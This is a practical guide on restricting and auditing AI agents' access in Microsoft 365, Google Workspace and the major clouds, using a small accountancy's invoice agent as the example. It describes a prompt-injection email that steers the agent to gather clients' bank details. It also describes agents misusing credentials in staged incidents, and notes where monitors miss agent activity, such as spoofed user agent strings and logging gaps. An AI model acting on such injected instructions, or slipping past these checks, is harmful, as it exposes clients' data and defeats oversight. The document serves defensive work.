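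Once the provider excludes the invoice agent, the policy no longer applies to it. To keep the agent out of a particular service, such as a payroll product that uses Entra ID for sign-in, the firm needs a second policy that includes the agent, targets that product and blocks access. This works only if the product has a service principal in the firm's tenant. The firm still needs narrow permissions within each service, because a policy that blocked the agent from SharePoint would cut it off from the invoice site as well as any payroll files there.

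### Choosing agents by blueprint or label

A policy that targets a blueprint also covers agent identities created from it later. This is convenient for blocking agents but riskier for approving them. If the accountancy excludes the invoice agent's blueprint from its block policy, the policy won't block any new agent created from that blueprint, including one created by an attacker who has stolen the blueprint's secret. A firm with one agent should therefore exclude that agent's identity instead of the blueprint.

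A firm can also select agents by custom security attribute, a label whose name and value the firm defines. Microsoft's examples include "DataSensitivity", with values from "Public" to "Restricted", and "ForPublicUse", which is true or false. An administrator could block every agent labelled "Confidential", and the policy would automatically cover agents that receive the label later. The firm can label its services in the same way and use both sets of labels in one policy.

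The main danger is forgetting to label an agent. A policy that blocks only agents labelled "unapproved" would let it in. Blocking all agents except those labelled "approved" is much better, because the unlabelled agent is kept out and its user will probably complain, which reveals the mistake.

The accountancy doesn't need labels for a single agent. They make more sense for an IT provider that wants to use the same policy for dozens of similar firms.

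### Agents with their own user account

If the partners give the invoice agent its own mailbox, the subject of its tokens is the agent's user account. Policies for employees do not apply to this account. *Microsoft Entra Agent ID* reports Microsoft's clarification that a policy assigned through the "Users" setting never covers these accounts, whether it targets all users, a group or an administrator role.

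An IT provider who adds the account to the all-staff group therefore gives the agent the group's files without the group's Conditional Access rules.

The policy that blocks unapproved agent identities doesn't cover the agent's user account either, even if the provider selected agents by blueprint. Microsoft treats agent identities and agents' user accounts as separate types, and a policy for one cannot target the other. The accountancy would need a second block policy that includes all agents' user accounts and excludes the one it has approved. Microsoft still labelled this option a preview in June 2026.

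The device requirement is mainly for desktop agents. In Microsoft's design, such an agent runs on a Windows 365 Cloud PC for Agents, a Windows computer in Microsoft's cloud. The firm manages this computer through Intune, Microsoft's device management service, so Entra ID can check whether it meets the firm's rules, as it would with an employee's laptop. In June, agents could pass this check only on these machines.

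An agent that runs directly in the cloud has no device to check, so the device requirement would always block it. Microsoft's solution is a condition that limits the policy to sessions started from a device, which means the policy doesn't apply to cloud agents at all. A Copilot Studio agent like the accountancy's runs in the cloud, so the firm must choose between blocking it and letting it in.

Policies can also stop all agent activity under Entra ID in an emergency. Microsoft describes a set of three: one blocks agent identities, one blocks agents' user accounts and one blocks employees from signing in to agents. If the firm knows which agent is misbehaving, disabling that agent is simpler. Otherwise, the policies can stop every agent without changing its settings, although agents may continue to use tokens they already have. An IT provider could create the policies in advance, check their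 effect in report-only mode and switch them on only in an emergency.

### Security defaults or Conditional Access

None of these policies applies while security defaults are on. Security defaults are Microsoft's free, fixed set of sign-in protections, which include multifactor authentication for staff. A firm can't use them alongside Conditional Access, so to add one policy for its agent, the accountancy would have to turn them off and manage all its sign-in rules itself.

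The IT provider would need to write policies for people first. Microsoft's recommended policies include blocking legacy authentication (older sign-in methods that cannot use multifactor authentication) and requiring administrators to use phishing-resistant sign-in methods. The provider would also add the baseline policy for all users, test them all in report-only mode, then turn off security defaults and turn on the new policies in the same session.

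A provider might turn off security defaults and write only the agent policy. The firm would then block unknown agents but let employees sign in with a password alone. That would be a poor trade-off, because someone with the office manager's password would not need an agent to open everything she can.

New policies should not rely on codes sent by text message. Microsoft will retire its own text-message and voice codes on 1 February 2027, according to *Conditional Access*, a web page that tracks changes to Microsoft's documentation and notices. Firms that want to keep using such codes will have to buy the service from a telecoms provider.

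The choice also involves money, since agent policies have required an Agent 365 licence since August, according to *Licensing Conditional Access* (2026).

Security defaults are a reasonable choice for an accountancy that has one agent with narrow permissions and an IT provider that mostly just fixes problems. The firm can still limit permissions, use the consent settings and disable an agent. It mainly loses the automatic blocking of unapproved agents, and can reduce that risk by turning off user consent and the setting that lets employees create blueprints.

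Conditional Access makes more sense if the firm already pays for it and has someone to maintain it. The firm's policies for employees also apply to agents that work on their behalf, so the firm gains some control over agents even before it writes policies specifically for them.

### Agents inside an employee's session

Desktop and browser agents are much harder to control with Entra ID. Suppose an office manager signs in to Microsoft 365 on her work laptop, completes multifactor authentication and then tells a browser agent to tidy up the client folders. Entra ID has checked her identity, device and location, and the agent then works with her access.

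The agent has no token in its own name, so policies for agent identities don't apply. The policy that stops employees from signing in to agents doesn't apply either, because the browser is opening SharePoint, not an agent registered in Entra ID. Stricter sign-in rules would make little difference, since the manager would complete the extra step herself and the agent would then continue.

Entra ID can distinguish between accounts, between registered applications, and between managed and unmanaged devices. If a desktop agent signs in through its own registered application, an administrator can refuse consent or block that application. But if the agent works in the same browser as the user, Entra ID can't tell the agent's clicks from the user's.

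A browser sends a short description of itself, called a user agent string, which an honest agent could use to identify itself. Microsoft warns that software can modify these strings and that Entra ID does not verify them, so a firm can't rely on them to keep agents out.

The firm can regain separate records and limits by giving the agent its own user account on a Cloud PC. The agent can then open only what that account can, and a policy can block it without affecting the manager. This setup is probably more complex than a 20-person firm wants for an assistant that fills in forms. A simpler precaution is to run the agent in a browser profile where the manager hasn't signed in to the bank or payroll service. This protects Microsoft 365 less, because one sign-in there usually opens both mail and files.

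Microsoft is also trying to find these agents on the computers where they run. *Microsoft targets the 'agentic insider' with new controls for rogue AI agents* (Riley, 2026) reported that Microsoft's discovery tools could recognise 60 types of local agents, including the programming agents Claude Code and Codex, after the company added 35 types in October. Microsoft is extending agent identities to the agents it finds, including unknown ones. In November it described new controls that restrict a risky local agent while the employee keeps her own access. These controls would address the main difficulty with session-based agents, but they depend on detecting the agent on the computer, which a sign-in check cannot do.

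### Access that changes with risk

Microsoft also offers policies that respond to an agent's risk level. Entra ID Protection, its service for detecting compromised accounts, rates the likelihood that an attacker has compromised the agent as low, medium or high. The feature was in preview in June 2026. Microsoft's instructions explain how to block agent identities at high risk and agents' user accounts at medium or high risk. Microsoft also manages ready-made policies that automatically block high-risk agents, according to its May guide.

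The accountancy could block its invoice agent at medium risk. If a false alarm stopped the agent for a morning, staff could write the replies themselves. A firm whose agent takes orders overnight might reasonably block it only at high risk.

On 19 October 2026 Microsoft announced a more gradual system, meant to address what Hayete Gallot, who runs its security business, called the "agentic insider" problem. According to Riley, Gallot argued that companies can't fully trust advanced models because the models may reach a goal in ways nobody intended. Nine days earlier, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had written that companies should treat models as insider risks and keep safeguards outside them.

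The system has three main parts:

- **Dynamic Agent Risk** gives each agent a continuously updated score, using signals from Microsoft's identity, device, cloud and network tools. The score rises when the agent's behaviour departs from what its user or organisation intended.
- **Dynamic Conditional Access** restricts the agent as the score rises. The agent might first lose the ability to change anything while it can still read. Microsoft's system can hold actions with a higher impact until a verified person approves them. At the highest risk, it isolates or stops the software environment in which the agent runs.
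- **Dynamic Permissions** gives an agent the access it needs for one task and only for as long as the task lasts. Companywide limits prevent the agent from having more authority than the person it works for.

An attacker might send an email containing instructions for the accountancy's agent to collect bank details from every client's folder. A sudden search through hundreds of documents might raise the agent's risk score, and the agent would then lose the ability to save drafts. This could keep the bank details out of a reply. An ordinary Conditional Access policy would not keep them out, because the agent already has a valid token.

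A smaller attack would be harder to catch. If the email asks for one other client's details, the agent opens one more document in a site it uses every morning. That may look like normal work, and the draft could be ready before the score changes. Read-only access is also only a partial safeguard for an agent that talks to people, because its answers could still reveal what it reads.

Human approval is awkward for a small firm too. An action stopped at six in the morning would have to wait until the office manager or IT provider could approve it, which is acceptable for invoice replies. The approver also needs to understand why the system stopped the action, and a firm without security staff may have nobody who does.

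### What has been announced and what is available

Microsoft's October announcement described how the parts should work together, but some of them may not have been ready to use. At its Ignite conference on 17 November, Microsoft moved Dynamic Agent Risk to preview and said the score would appear in the Microsoft 365 admin centre, Entra and two of its other security products. Its list of highlights for Agent 365 did not say whether Dynamic Conditional Access or Dynamic Permissions had been released or was in preview.

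Microsoft (2026) previewed two related features at the same conference. The first extends Privileged Identity Management, which grants powerful roles only when someone needs them, to AI agents. Like Dynamic Permissions, it aims to remove permanent access. The second, policy plans, lets an administrator define shared conditions once and apply several rules under them, and includes templates for agents. A template could save the accountancy's IT provider some work, though a firm with two or three policies has little to consolidate.

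| Control | Latest status |
|---|---|
| Blocking agent identities | Documented without a preview label, 23 November 2026 |
| Policies for agents' user accounts, including device and network checks | Preview, June 2026 |
| Blocking by Entra ID Protection's agent risk level | Preview, June 2026 |
| Policy plans with agent templates | Preview, 17 November 2026 |
| Temporary privileged access for agents | Preview, 17 November 2026 |
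| Dynamic Agent Risk | Preview, 17 November 2026 |
| Dynamic Conditional Access | Announced 19 October 2026, no confirmed release |
| Dynamic Permissions | Announced 19 October 2026, no confirmed release |

The June entries may be out of date, so an IT provider should check the label in the firm's own admin centre. The firm should not give an agent broad access now in the expectation that Microsoft will later use the two controls at the bottom of the table to narrow it automatically. Those controls may also be unavailable on a low-cost plan. Abdo (2026), in *Agents are your newest insiders. Security must move at their speed*, presented the October features as part of Microsoft 365 E7, a plan that bundles Agent 365 with other security products, and of Project Perception, a separate security system.

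Microsoft is also giving Entra identities to agents from other companies' platforms, including Salesforce, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and expects to complete the rollout in December. An administrator will then be able to apply supported Conditional Access policies to those agents, such as when one tries to read the firm's mail in Microsoft 365. An agent that works only on customer records inside Salesforce may never need a token from Entra ID, in which case the firm has to limit it with Salesforce's own controls.

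## Microsoft 365: logs of what an agent did

Once an agent has a token, a firm depends on logs to find out what the agent did with it. Microsoft 365 has no single log for this, and an investigator may need four:

- **Entra sign-in logs** record sign-ins and token requests by people and software.
- **Entra audit logs** record changes to the directory, such as a new consent, a new agent or a new credential on an application.
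- **The Purview audit log** records work with mail, files, Teams and Copilot. Purview is Microsoft's service for data protection and compliance.
- **Microsoft Graph activity logs** record each request that software sends through Graph, including which mailbox or file it asked for.

Microsoft (2026) describes its AI records as "metadata-first", meaning they cover who used a system, when, and which resources it accessed. They are much better evidence that an agent opened a file than of why it did. In June Microsoft published a playbook for investigating Copilot and Azure AI services. In the playbook, investigators first establish who was active and when, then what the system opened, and finally look at warnings such as a suspected prompt injection.

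### How long the records last

| Log | Fields that can identify an agent | Plan required | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entra sign-in logs | agentType, agentSubjectType, parentAppId (the blueprint) | Any | 7 days on the free edition, 30 days with Entra ID P1 or P2 |
| Entra audit logs | agentType, blueprintId | Any | 7 days on the free edition, 30 days with Entra ID P1 or P2 |
| Purview audit log | AgentId in some records, otherwise the application's ID or name | A plan with standard auditing | 180 days, or 365 with E5 |
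| Graph activity logs | AppId, which holds the agent identity's ID | Entra ID P1 or P2 | None unless the firm exports them |

Entra ID P1 and P2 are paid editions, and E5 is a high-end enterprise plan. The exact Entra periods come from Microsoft's documentation for its Chinese cloud, but Microsoft's global guidance gives the same range of 7 to 30 days. The Purview periods come from *Auditing Copilot agent changes with Microsoft Purview* (Asböck, 2026).

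Seven days is short for a firm that learns of mistakes from its clients. A client might take two weeks to notice that a reply contained someone else's bank details, and by then an accountancy on the free edition would have lost the sign-in records. Buying P1 at that point would not recover them, because an upgrade preserves only data still within the seven days.

Purview retention does not depend on the Entra edition, so the same firm could still have about six months of mail and file records if auditing is on. Purview also receives Entra events, so it may still have a record of a consent that has disappeared from Entra's own log.

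Some firms pay to keep Purview records for up to ten years. According to *Control 1.7*, an unofficial compliance guide that cites Microsoft, records of activity by service principals and applications can be kept for no more than one year. That limit would probably apply to the records of an agent that acts under its own identity, even if the firm keeps its employees' records for longer.

Microsoft collects Graph activity logs only after an administrator turns them on, and the firm has to send them to a storage account or an analytics tool to keep them. A 20-person accountancy with one narrowly limited agent can reasonably do without them, though it loses some detail about where requests came from.

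### Finding the agent in the sign-in logs

Entra ID has four types of sign-in log, and Microsoft says agents may appear in any of them. An IT provider who checks only ordinary user sign-ins will mostly see sign-ins by people. Someone with the Reports Reader role can use the "Is Agent" filter in the admin centre.

In May 2026, Graeber staged three incidents for the security firm Red Canary and published the resulting records in *Investigating suspicious AI workflows in Microsoft Entra Agent ID*. In the first, an agent sent a suspicious email on a user's behalf. In the second, an agent's user account posted a link in Teams. In the third, an agent working in its own name added a credential to a blueprint. The table combines these records with Microsoft's guidance on where to look.

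| How the agent gains access | Sign-in log | Whom the record names | agentSubjectType |
|---|---|---|---|
| On behalf of a signed-in user | Non-interactive user sign-ins | The user, with the agent as the application | notAgentic |
| Under its own identity | Service principal sign-ins | The agent identity | notAgentic |
| Through its own user account | Non-interactive user sign-ins | The agent's user account, with the agent identity as the application | agentIDuser |

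In a non-interactive sign-in, Entra ID issues a token without asking the user to do anything. A person opening an agent's chat window appears separately, as an ordinary user sign-in.

The agentType field was agenticAppInstance in all three of Graeber's sign-in records. That value shows that an agent identity was involved but not how the agent gained access. Microsoft provides no field that directly records the method of access, so an investigator has to infer it from the log type and the agentSubjectType value.

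The records can also mislead someone who reads them quickly. When Graeber's agent obtained a token on a user's behalf, the sign-in record showed that multifactor authentication had succeeded, but Entra ID was relying on an earlier check.

### Changes to agents and their permissions

Entra audit logs use the same event names for agents as for other accounts. A new blueprint appears as "Add application", a new agent identity as "Add service principal" and a new agent's user account as "Add user". An IT provider could easily mistake these events for routine changes, so Microsoft includes a field called agentType to mark the accounts involved. Another, blueprintId, links an agent to its blueprint.

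These fields were unreliable in Graeber's test. When his agent added a secret to a blueprint, the audit record Graeber published marked both the agent and the blueprint as "notAgentic". It also lacked an IP address and any token ID that would connect it to a sign-in. He had to match the records by time and by the agent's ID, which is more error-prone in a busy tenant. Agent identities were still in preview, and Microsoft may have corrected the fields since, but a provider should look up an unfamiliar ID before deciding that it isn't an agent.

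Purview separately records some of the changes that administrators make to Copilot agents. In Asböck's test, it recorded when he blocked an agent and when he disabled outside agents across the tenant. It did not record actions involving Microsoft's prebuilt agents or SharePoint agents, even when he blocked them through Agent 365.

### One client file under three access patterns

If the accountancy's agent opens a document containing a client's bank details, Purview should record a FileAccessed event with the time and the file's full path. The event's other details depend on how the agent gained access. The IT provider should confirm these details with a test file, because they are based on Microsoft's field definitions and Graeber's records of other events.

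If the office manager asked the agent to answer a query and it opened a file to do so, the UserId field in the file record would contain her address. The agent should appear only in the fields for the application's ID and name. Anyone who searched for files the manager opened and didn't check those fields could conclude that she opened the file herself.

Graeber's email record was clearer because it included the user's address as well as the IDs of the agent and its blueprint. But Microsoft's common list of Purview fields does not include AgentId, so a firm can't count on finding it in file records.

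If the agent ran at six in the morning under its own identity, UserId would probably contain "app@sharepoint", and no employee should appear in the record. SharePoint uses this value for applications with organisation-wide permissions, so the provider again needs the application's ID or name to tell which application acted.

If the agent used its own user account, the file record would contain that account's address and could look exactly like the record of a colleague's work. In Graeber's Teams example, Purview listed the sender as a regular user and had no agent field. Teams had labelled the message as coming from an agent, but in the logs only the sign-in record showed this. The free edition of Entra ID keeps that record for only a week. Giving the account an obvious name, such as "invoice-agent", is free and would prevent much of the confusion.

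An investigator can connect these records through the token. Graeber's mail and Teams records in Purview contained a unique token ID, which also appeared in the sign-in log and the Graph activity log. If a file record has one too, the provider can take these steps:

1. Find the FileAccessed event and copy the token ID.
2. Search the sign-in logs for the same ID, to learn which agent received the token and how.
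3. Search the Graph activity logs, if the firm keeps them, for other requests made with that token.

The third step can reveal what else the agent opened while it held the token. For both the email and the Teams message, the Graph and sign-in logs also contained the IP address Graeber's request came from, whereas Purview recorded an address belonging to Microsoft.

Graeber's email also shows why a firm should check the logs as well as the mailbox. Purview recorded the recipient, the subject ("Here is your invoice") and a setting to keep Exchange from saving the message in Sent Items, so a user who looked in that folder might have found nothing.

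### When the logs name only a person

The "Is Agent" filter will not find the actions of a browser agent that works in an employee's signed-in session, because Microsoft 365 records them as the employee's. The firm would need evidence from the computer or the agent's own history to distinguish the agent's actions from the employee's.

When a Copilot Studio connector uses its maker's credentials, the file record may well name the maker, even if someone else asked the question. The separate Copilot record should name the person who asked. An investigator who checks only the file record could blame the wrong person.

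When an agent runs on an ordinary service principal, the records identify the application but do not mark it as an agent, so the provider has to know in advance which applications are agents. For a firm with three or four agents, a short list of names and IDs is enough.

### Recovering the text behind an action

Standard auditing in Microsoft Purview includes dedicated records for Copilot and agents built in Copilot Studio. A record can contain the agent's name and ID, the person who used it, and the files and emails it opened to produce an answer. For each file, it can list the sensitivity label, whether the agent read or changed the file, and whether a policy blocked access. One field marks files in which Microsoft detected a prompt injection.

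The agent's ID in these records may differ from its ID in Entra ID. The IDs in Microsoft's examples begin with "CopilotStudio" and the kind of agent, but the mail record in Graeber's test used the plain Entra ID number. A search for one form could miss records that use the other.

The audit records for Copilot don't include the text of prompts or responses. Microsoft's documentation for Agent 365 says the audit log captures both, but Microsoft's list of fields for Copilot records contains only message IDs and a few flags. The text is stored in the user's mailbox, where an administrator can search for it with eDiscovery, Microsoft's tool for collecting evidence for legal cases. For agents built in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's documentation says that another Purview tool, Data Security Posture Management for AI, "attempts to retrieve" the related chat text, so the firm shouldn't assume that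 the text will always be available.

Microsoft charges extra for audit records of users' conversations with non-Microsoft AI applications. It bills by the number of records and keeps them for 180 days. Without these records, the firm may still be able to see in the ordinary mail and file records that a meeting-notes service read someone's calendar or opened a document, but it would have to ask the vendor what the employee typed. An agent that also works in Google Workspace or AWS leaves separate records there.

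The accountancy's agent is a harder case because an incoming email can start it without anyone chatting with it. If the email contained a malicious instruction, the best evidence is the email itself. The agent's permission to save drafts also lets it delete messages, so the firm should keep a copy of incoming mail somewhere the agent can't change it. Purview has an event for reading mail, and the provider might be able to show that the agent read the message and opened another client's file a few seconds later. That would be strong circumstantial evidence, but no field records the model's reasons for opening the file.

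### Gaps in the logs themselves

In 2025 the security researcher Zack Korman disclosed that Microsoft 365 Copilot's audit records could be incomplete, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1218*. Microsoft reportedly rated the problem "important" and fixed it on 17 August 2025, but chose not to notify customers or list it in the public catalogue of software flaws.

Knowles (2026), writing for the monitoring company Datadog, reported another gap soon afterwards. From at least 29 August to 25 September 2025, Copilot Studio did not log some changes that administrators made to agents, including changes to sharing, authentication and logging. Microsoft gave this problem the same rating and fixed it too.

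A firm that relied on these logs could have concluded that nothing had happened when Microsoft had not recorded the activity. Few small firms can recheck that period, since Purview deletes records after a year at most unless the firm has paid for longer retention. For current incidents, the provider should compare two logs where possible. A sign-in by the agent with no file or mail activity afterwards may be harmless, but it could mean that records are missing.

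### Alerts for a firm without security staff

Nobody at the accountancy will read logs every morning, so the firm needs a few alerts that fire rarely enough for someone to investigate each one.

**New consent.** When a user or administrator grants a delegated permission, Entra ID logs "Add delegated permission grant". A firm that has turned off user consent, as Petri's *The Agents Entra Can’t See* recommends, should see this event only when its IT provider has approved a permission, so an unexpected alert is worth a call to the provider. Granting an application permission logs a different event, which needs its own alert rule.

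The alert should include the address of the person who consented, the permissions granted, and whether the grant covers one user or everyone. In Graeber's example, the grant covered all users. The display name was "Azure ESTS Service", a Microsoft component, and the user's address was in another field.

**A new credential on an application** is logged as "Update application – Certificates and secrets management". The rule should cover every application, because a rule limited to accounts marked as agents would have missed the secret in Graeber's test. Microsoft holds the blueprint for the accountancy's Copilot Studio agent, so the firm should rarely see this event except when the provider sets up or maintains another product.

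If nobody can explain a new credential, the provider should remove it and search the service principal sign-ins for its ID to see whether anyone has used it.

**Unusual volume of reads.** This rule counts the files the agent opens in a day. If the invoice agent normally opens 30 to 50, the firm might set the limit at 150 and adjust it after the first month-end. The provider would have to build the count as a scheduled search or a rule in an analytics tool. The rule could catch an agent that works through every client's folder, but not one that opens a single wrong file.

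The rule should count only FileAccessed events by the agent. Office 365 for IT Pros' *An Explosion of Audit Events for Legacy SharePoint Online Authentication* described a large number of unwanted records that Office programs such as Word generated after Microsoft retired an old SharePoint sign-in method on 1 May 2026. A rule that counted all audit events would have raised false alarms.

Purview's activity alerts may be the simplest way to send the consent and credential warnings. Microsoft has announced that it will remove event alerts, a separate feature, from Purview's audit tool, so older setup instructions may no longer work. Providers that monitor sign-ins for several clients also need to update their rules, because Microsoft's *Extend Sign-In Log Monitoring to Cover Agent Identity Traffic* warns that existing rules do not recognise the new agentType values.

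Someone has to open the alerts promptly because in Defender for Office 365 Plan 1, Microsoft's email security product, the details of activity alerts are kept for only seven days, although general information about an alert is kept for 90. The accountancy should send each alert to the office manager and the IT provider. The manager is more likely to know whether the agent had a reason to open 200 files that day, and the provider can disable the agent if it did not.

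## Google Workspace, AWS, Azure and Google Cloud

Google Workspace gives agents access much as Microsoft 365 does. An employee or administrator grants permissions, which Google calls scopes, and Google issues a token that carries them. Google's default settings are looser. Employees can sign in to any outside app unless an administrator changes the setting, and the app can request any data the firm has not restricted. Microsoft has required an administrator's approval for most outside access to files and mail since 2025, but an accountancy on Google Workspace has to set up similar protection itself.

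### Reviewing connected apps

An administrator with the Service Settings privilege can find out which outside apps already have access:

1. In the Google Admin console, open Menu > Security > Access and data control > API controls.
2. Click "Manage App Access".
3. In the "Accessed apps" section, click "View list".
4. Select an app to see the scopes it has requested.
5. Change its access if necessary.

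The list also shows how many people use each app. A new app typically appears 24 to 48 hours after someone authorises it, so the administrator may not see an app that an employee connected earlier that day.

Google offers four access settings:

| Setting | What the app can request |
|---|---|
| Trusted | Data from all Workspace services, including restricted ones |
| Specific Google data | Only the scopes an administrator has listed |
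| Limited | Data from services the administrator has left unrestricted |
| Blocked | Nothing |

"Specific Google data" is a better choice than "Trusted" for the accountancy's invoice agent, even if the firm has checked the app, because "Trusted" removes most of the limits.

The administrator can also restrict a whole service, such as Calendar. For Gmail, Drive and Chat, the administrator can limit the restriction to the scopes Google considers high-risk. Google's high-risk list for Gmail includes permission to send mail, which Microsoft's managed consent list omits. When an administrator restricts a service, Google revokes the tokens of apps the firm hasn't approved. This removes forgotten approvals, which Microsoft's changes left in place, but a product the staff need may stop working, so the administrator should review the list of connected apps first.

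For apps nobody has configured, the accountancy could allow only basic sign-in, which lets staff sign in to websites with their Google accounts and shares only their name, email address and profile picture. An optional setting lets staff request access to a blocked app, and the administrator then approves or dismisses the request.

Gmail's scope for creating drafts, gmail.compose, also lets an app send mail, unlike Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite, so it is a poor fit for an agent that should only write drafts. To make sure a person checks every reply, the accountancy could give the agent read-only access to Gmail and have it write suggested replies in a shared document.

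Google has begun to add controls designed for agents. On 4 May 2026, it announced an AI control center in the Admin console that shows security and governance settings in one place (*Securely manage AI and agent access to Workspace data*, 2026). Google aimed it at "enterprise organizations", so a small firm should check whether its edition includes it. According to a summary on thenote.app, Google has also announced administrator controls for Workspace Studio, its tool for building automated workflows, including a dashboard where administrators can suspend a workflow or particular scopes.

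### Domain-wide delegation

Google's *Control API access with domain-wide delegation* describes how to give software access to users' data without asking them for consent. A super administrator enters the software's ID and lists the scopes it may use. The software often runs under a service account, a Google Cloud account for software.

Under domain-wide delegation, scopes limit the type of data the software can reach, but not whose data. If the accountancy grants its agent read access to Gmail this way, the agent can impersonate any of the 20 employees and read the partners' mail as well as the invoice queries. Microsoft's application permissions can be just as broad, but Exchange has roles that limit an agent to chosen mailboxes.

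Domain-wide delegation also creates a route into the firm's mail through Google Cloud, because a developer who can create keys or tokens for the service account may be able to use its access without an administrator role in Workspace. Google's *Domain-wide delegation best practices* advises firms to keep such accounts in a separate project, limit who can edit that project and avoid service account keys. It recommends avoiding domain-wide delegation if user consent or direct service account access is enough.

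A simpler option is for the accountancy to give the invoice mailbox its own Workspace user account, sign in once and consent to the agent. The agent can then access only that mailbox in Gmail and only the Drive files that account can open. The firm pays for one more licence, but the agent can still run unattended.

Administrators can check existing grants under API controls > Manage Domain Wide Delegation. Migration tools are especially worth checking because firms may leave their access in place after the move. According to Google, deleting a client's authorisation immediately stops the applications that depend on it. A firm with at least two super administrators can also require a second one to approve new grants.

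### Context-Aware Access and its gaps

Context-Aware Access is Google's closest equivalent to Conditional Access. An administrator can use it to allow access only from certain countries, network addresses or company-owned devices. For Workspace's core services, Google rechecks these conditions after sign-in, for example when an employee moves from the office to a coffee shop. Entra ID, by contrast, usually checks its policies when an application requests a new token.

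Many small firms don't have Context-Aware Access. Google's *Protect your business with Context-Aware Access* lists the supported editions as Frontline Standard and Plus, Enterprise Standard and Plus, the equivalent Education editions, Enterprise Essentials Plus and Cloud Identity Premium. The list includes none of the Business editions. In a firm with mixed licences, a policy for all staff has no effect on people without a supported edition, and the administrator could wrongly believe it protects everyone.

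Context-aware access policies can apply to an outside agent that works for an employee. Google's *Context aware access policies for first and third party applications* (2023) extended them to apps that request Workspace data through an API. But an administrator can exempt a trusted app, and an exemption made to fix a broken connection could easily remain after it is no longer needed.

Google's documentation is less clear about agents that run under a service account. Google says the policies do not restrict service accounts' access to its APIs, but it also warns on the same page that Drive policies can block backup tools unless the administrator exempts their service accounts. A firm should test its own agent rather than rely on either statement.

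### What Google logs

Google's *OAuth log events* describes the log of apps that receive access through OAuth, the standard behind these consent prompts. The log includes the app's name and the API it called. The "By an agent" field shows whether an AI agent performed the action, and other fields give the agent's name and ID. The field for the agent's product supports only Workspace Studio so far, though Google plans to support more agents. A "False" value in "By an agent" therefore may not rule out an outside agent.

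The log records individual API calls only in Enterprise Standard and Plus, the equivalent Education editions and Cloud Identity Premium. An accountancy on a Business edition could see in the log that an employee had connected a meeting-notes service, but not the individual requests the service made afterwards. Those requests can matter in an investigation. In the Vercel breach, for example, the attackers got in with a stolen OAuth token, according to Help Net Security's *The modern attack chain* (2026), a sponsored article by a security vendor.

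A separate log helps when a policy blocks something unexpectedly. According to Google's *Access Evaluation log events*, the log shows which policies affected a request, whether Google allowed the request and why.

### Roles and stored keys in the cloud

The accountancy would need to manage permissions in Amazon Web Services (AWS), Azure or Google Cloud only if its IT provider or a developer built an agent there. The agent might read invoices from cloud storage instead of SharePoint. It would need an identity, and whoever built it would have to choose between a stored key and temporary credentials.

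A stored AWS access key works until someone disables or deletes it. Developers often save these keys in configuration files, which can end up in backups or shared code. Anyone who copies a key can usually use it from anywhere.

A role has no permanent key. Its trust policy controls who or what may use it, and its permissions policy controls what they may do. AWS gives the agent temporary credentials for the role. These last one hour by default when software requests them directly, and never more than 12 hours, after which anyone who finds them in a log file cannot use them.

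However, an attacker who controls the computer the agent runs on can keep requesting new credentials, so the role's permissions still determine how much damage they can do.

AWS checks those permissions each time the agent makes a request, so if the IT provider removes access to a folder, a running agent normally loses that access almost immediately. In Microsoft 365, an agent may keep using a withdrawn permission until its current token expires.

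A permission boundary limits what a role can do but grants no permissions itself, so a role can generally use only the permissions that both its own policy and the boundary allow. If the IT provider lets a freelance developer create roles for the accountancy's agents, it can require each new role to have a boundary that covers only the invoice storage. The role then can't open payroll, even if the developer writes a policy that allows access to everything. A 20-person firm with one agent and one administrator gains little from a boundary.

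CloudTrail is AWS's activity log. It keeps 90 days of management events, such as creating a role or changing a policy, at no charge. It doesn't record file reads by default. To record them, the firm has to turn on "data events" and pay for them, and it can't recover earlier events.

### An AWS policy for one folder

This policy lets the accountancy's agent find and read files in one folder. S3 is AWS's file storage service, and a bucket is its top-level container.

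```json
{
  "Version": "2012-10-17",
  "Statement": [
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:ListBucket",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-accountancy-files",
      "Condition": {
        "StringLike": { "s3:prefix": "invoices/*" }
      }
    },
    {
      "Effect": "Allow",
      "Action": "s3:GetObject",
      "Resource": "arn:aws:s3:::example-accountancy-files/invoices/*"
    }
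  ]
}
```

| Line | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Version | The version of AWS's policy language. The firm should not change it to today's date. |
| Statement | Starts the list of rules. |
| Effect: Allow | Grants the action below it. AWS refuses anything that no policy allows. |
| Action: s3:ListBucket | Lets the agent see file names. |
| Resource, in the first rule | Names the bucket. |
| Condition | Introduces a test that each request must pass. |
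| StringLike | Lets the agent list only names that begin with "invoices/". |
| Action: s3:GetObject | Lets the agent read a file, but not change or delete it. |
| Resource, in the second rule | Covers every file in the invoices folder and its subfolders. |

Without the condition, the agent could see the names of payroll files even though it could not open them, and a name such as "redundancies-january.pdf" reveals confidential information.

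The agent is limited to this folder only if no other policy gives it more access. AWS adds together the permissions from all the policies on a role, and a policy on the bucket itself can grant more. The IT provider should therefore test whether the agent can read a file outside the folder as well as one inside it. If the firm encrypts the bucket with its own key, the agent also needs permission to decrypt the files.

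### The same agent in Azure or Google Cloud

Azure's equivalent is a managed identity, an account in Entra ID for software that runs in Azure. Azure creates and replaces the credentials, so the developer doesn't have to store them. A system-assigned identity belongs to one resource, such as a virtual machine, and is deleted with it. A user-assigned identity exists separately, and several resources can share it. The accountancy should use an identity that only its agent uses, because a shared identity gives every program that uses it the same access.

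Each role assignment in Azure also has a scope, which can be a whole subscription, a group of resources or a single resource. A role assigned on a subscription covers everything inside it. For read access to files, the provider could assign Storage Blob Data Reader on one storage container. The more general Contributor role normally lets its holder fetch the storage account's keys and use them to open all the files in the account. As of 2025, Conditional Access policies did not cover managed identities, which makes the scope more important.

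In Google Cloud, a developer can attach a service account to the program that runs the agent. Google then supplies short-lived tokens, so the developer doesn't need to download a key. The main thing to check is the default service account, which Google warns receives the Editor role unless an administrator disables the automatic grant. That role lets the account read and change all resources in a project. The accountancy should create a separate account and give it the Storage Object Viewer role on the invoice bucket alone.

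| | AWS | Azure | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity without a stored key | Role | Managed identity | Attached service account |
| Simple limit for reading files | One folder in a bucket | One container | One bucket |
| Records of file reads | CloudTrail data events | Storage resource logs | Data Access audit logs |
| Records on by default | No | No | No |

File access is easier to investigate in Microsoft 365, because standard auditing normally records when an agent opens a SharePoint file. A firm that moves its invoices to any of these clouds has to turn on equivalent logging before an incident occurs.

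### Connecting agents to tools with MCP

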